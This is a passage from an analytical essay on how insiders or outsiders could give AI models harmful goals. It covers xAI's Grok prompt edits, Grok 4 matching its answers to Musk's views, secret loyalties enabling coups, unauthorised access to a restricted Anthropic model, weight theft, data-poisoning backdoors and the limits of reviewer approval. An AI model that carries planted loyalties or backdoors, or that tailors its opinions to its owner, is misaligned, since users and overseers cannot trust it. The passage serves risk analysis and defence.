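xAI's engineers experimented with the instructions to find the cause, and blamed three of them. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. The company removed the old code and published a new set of instructions, but did not say who was responsible for the update. Willison noticed that the line about offending people had never appeared in the instructions xAI had published until then. Outsiders who read them could not have spotted the problem in advance.

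### What an insider can change

Nobody in these incidents seems to have wanted a catastrophe. The May edit pushed a political message, and xAI described the July update as a mistake. Grok didn't acquire a lasting goal either. As with ChaosGPT, the behaviour stopped when somebody removed the instructions.

The incidents show that one person could change the conduct of a model that millions of people could use. They also suggest that editing its instructions is a crude way to do this. The New York Times put questions from a political survey to Grok over several months. By 11 July, according to FlowingData (2025), xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions but to the left on about a third. The Decoder attributes most of these changes to short edits, which are quick and inexpensive. Fortune (2025) wrote that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the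 changes, but if he wanted a consistently right-wing chatbot, editing the instructions did not produce one.

Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, offers one reason in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). He says that language models don't precisely understand their instructions and are still only predicting the next word. He may be underestimating them, but the July incident fits his description because none of the three lines mentioned Jews or Hitler.

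The known incidents are probably the clumsiest. Anyone could see that something was wrong when Grok brought up South Africa in a conversation about baseball, but a smaller change might go unnoticed. In April 2025, tests found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation on X, although xAI said Grok's instructions had not changed. The Decoder speculates that xAI may have fine-tuned the model or adjusted its output in some other way. An insider with access to post-training could make such a change, and publishing the instructions would not reveal it.

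A model may also defer to its owner without anyone ordering it to. xAI said in July 2025 that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, the model sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said, to match its answer to theirs. Willison (2025) reports that xAI responded by adding an instruction to rely on independent analysis.

An insider could do much more than edit a chatbot's instructions. Researchers at AI companies often test "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the guardrails of the public version, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. Someone with access to one of these wouldn't have to strip the guardrails themselves. People who rely on downloaded models are months behind the public frontier, but insiders may be months ahead of it because they can also use models the company hasn't released.

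### People who would welcome a successor

Someone could accept the end of humanity without hating anybody. A few respected people in AI think that machines will replace humans and that this need not be bad. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, announced a talk in 2023 with the words "We should prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI".

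He gave his reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that humanity has no government or shared view that could decide the matter for everyone, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton also said that people can choose to see AI systems as their offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified.

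The first part of this is a prediction, and someone could accept all of it and still think the outcome terrible. Only the comparison with offspring suggests that the outcome would be good, and it assumes that the successors would be worth being proud of. If the orthogonality thesis is true, greater intelligence doesn't guarantee that, because a brilliant machine could have a goal as worthless as counting grains of sand on Boracay forever.

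Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly holds a similar view. In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a party conversation in which Page argued to Musk that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the result would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds go free. Page also accused Musk of prejudice against minds made of silicon, according to Tegmark. This second-hand report is weak evidence of what Page would do.

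Neither man has proposed killing anyone, and expecting a successor is very different from wanting to murder one's own species. Sutton doesn't run a frontier developer. Page stepped down as chief executive of Google's parent company in 2019, though he and his co-founder, Sergey Brin, kept a majority of the shareholder votes.

The view matters mainly because someone who held it while in charge of a powerful system might see less reason to keep the system under control, or to stop it once it began to escape. Most people would consider that negligent, but it wouldn't involve a deviant goal unless the person gave the AI the final goal of spreading digital life whether or not humans survived. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone at a frontier developer has tried to give an AI that goal.

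### Systems loyal to one person

Far more people want power than want everyone dead. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that the people most likely to seize power with AI are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. It focuses on systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

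Even dictators depend on soldiers, who can refuse to shoot, and civil servants, who can refuse to carry out orders. The argument is that if AI systems did this work, a leader could make them loyal to himself and would no longer need people who might refuse. He could also keep the most useful systems for himself and a few allies, so that nobody else had anything comparable to resist with.

Davidson and his co-authors also worry about *secret loyalties*, where an AI system serves one person's interests while appearing to serve its users. If the head of an AI company trained such a loyalty into a model and an army then built that model into its equipment, the officers would think they were in command until the model acted on the loyalty.

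Judging by the AuditBench models that slightly favoured Russia, a mild loyalty seems easy to train into a model. A coup would require a model to behave normally for months, recognise the right moment and then act competently against resistance, and nobody has shown that training can produce this. Auditors might also find the loyalty, as most of the teams did with the hidden objective that Anthropic trained into a model, but those teams knew there was something to look for. In a real case, the person who planted the loyalty might also decide whether anyone audited the model and how much access the auditors had.

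Loyalty to a would-be dictator is a deviant goal, since most people would reject it, but it differs from wanting to kill everyone because a dictator needs people to rule. He might still kill many of them, as several governments did in the twentieth century.

A government can control a frontier model without building one, by funding its developer, passing laws that bind that company or taking it over. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report on Chinese models that publishing open-weight models is a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. The committee also warned that these models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, which is in effect a worry that they may be secretly loyal to a state.

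The committee is part of a rival government and wants America to build alternatives, so its conclusions call for some caution. Even if it is right, a government that wants foreign customers to depend on its models has a strong reason to keep those customers alive. The finding is better evidence that a state can influence developers than that it wants anything like mass killing. But a worse government would inherit that influence if it came to power.

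### Outsiders who get in

Outsiders can try to get the same access as insiders. In April 2026, a small group on a private Discord channel gained access to Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, on the day the company announced it, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The others guessed the model's web address, using information about Anthropic's habits that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported two weeks later that the group still had access and had been using the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the group had affected its core systems.

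The group used the model without authorisation but did not steal its weights, and Anthropic could end the access once it found them. However, the restriction was supposed to give defenders a head start, which lasted less than a day over this group. Its members were interested in trying out new models, but a contractor's account and a good guess would also have been enough to let in a group interested in crime.

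Stealing the weights should be harder. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed five levels of security for them in a 2024 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The report includes 38 distinct ways to attack a developer, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs, one at level 3 can withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at level 5 can withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. A modern Aum Shinrikyo would probably fail against level 3 unless a state helped it or it had recruited a trusted employee.

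Outsiders can't easily tell which level a company has reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, though this is becoming less common. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It did not claim that these would stop states or sophisticated insiders. The first revision of a detailed standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026.

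Anthropic also said it limited how fast data could leave its systems, which works because model weights are large files. If a closed model were the size of Kimi K3 and the limit were one megabyte per second (an invented figure), copying the model out over the network would take 18 days, and somebody might notice in that time. The limit wouldn't stop an employee who could copy the weights onto a portable drive and carry it out of the building.

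No theft had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a thief would have good reason to keep quiet and a company might not know about the theft.

A departing employee can also take knowledge. RAND followed its report on weights with one on the techniques developers use to make models. It found that techniques are far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. This knowledge could help a willing builder who has money for chips but not for years of experiments, because a former employee of a frontier developer could tell them which experiments had already failed.

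### A few hundred documents

An outsider might influence a model without breaking in, because developers train models on text from the public internet. *Data poisoning* means adding text to the training data to plant a behaviour. Researchers usually assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions found that this was wrong for the models they tested. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on up to 260 billion tokens. Whatever the model's size, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.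 If each document had 1,000 tokens, that would be about one in every million tokens of the largest model's training data. They saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

The planted behaviour was simple, such as producing gibberish after a certain phrase, and a goal is much more complicated. The largest of these models was also tiny compared with Kimi K3. A developer's later training might weaken or remove the backdoor. An outsider who wanted an AI to kill people would get little from this method at present, since they wouldn't control the finished model and couldn't easily check whether the poisoning had worked.

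Poisoning a model's training data is more useful to an insider than editing a chatbot's instructions. The instructions are short enough for colleagues to read, and the company can undo an edit in a minute. But hardly anyone will read a few hundred documents added to a huge training set, and the company may have to retrain the model to remove their effect.

### How many people have to agree

The usual defence against a bad insider is to require a second person's approval. Suppose 500 employees can change a model, and one employee in a thousand would give it a deviant goal. (Both numbers are invented, and the second is probably much too high.) If each employee can act alone, there is a 39% chance that at least one of the 500 is willing. If every change needs approval from a second employee picked at random, the chance that there is a willing employee who gets a willing reviewer is about 0.05%.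 But if employees can choose their own reviewers, two willing people who know each other are enough, and there is a 9% chance that the 500 include at least two willing people.

Review helps a company much more if the company assigns the reviewers. The reviewers also have to be able to recognise a bad change, which is easier in a line of instructions than in a set of training documents. The company also has to enforce the review requirement, since xAI already had a review process in May 2025 and somebody got round it.

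Review does less to restrain the person at the top. xAI's reforms were meant to stop employees from changing Grok's instructions without approval, but they would not have stopped a change that Musk had ordered. An owner or chief executive can choose the reviewers, replace them or exempt a project from review. That person still needs somebody to do the work, but one competent engineer can fine-tune a model on a few thousand examples, and the engineer may not know what the examples are for.

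Employees can refuse, resign or tell a journalist, and a plan that required weeks of computing on the company's chips would give them time to find out about it. Their resistance is probably the strongest protection against an owner who wanted something monstrous. It works better against a plan for mass murder, which almost any employee would refuse to help with, than against a plan to make an AI loyal to the owner, which looks like ordinary obedience to the boss.

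The protection also weakens as AI systems take over more of the work. Claude already writes more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Transformer. AI reviewers might be better than tired humans at noticing a malicious change, and a well-trained model might refuse to help make one. But someone who can change the AI reviewers' instructions may not need anyone else's agreement to get a malicious change through.
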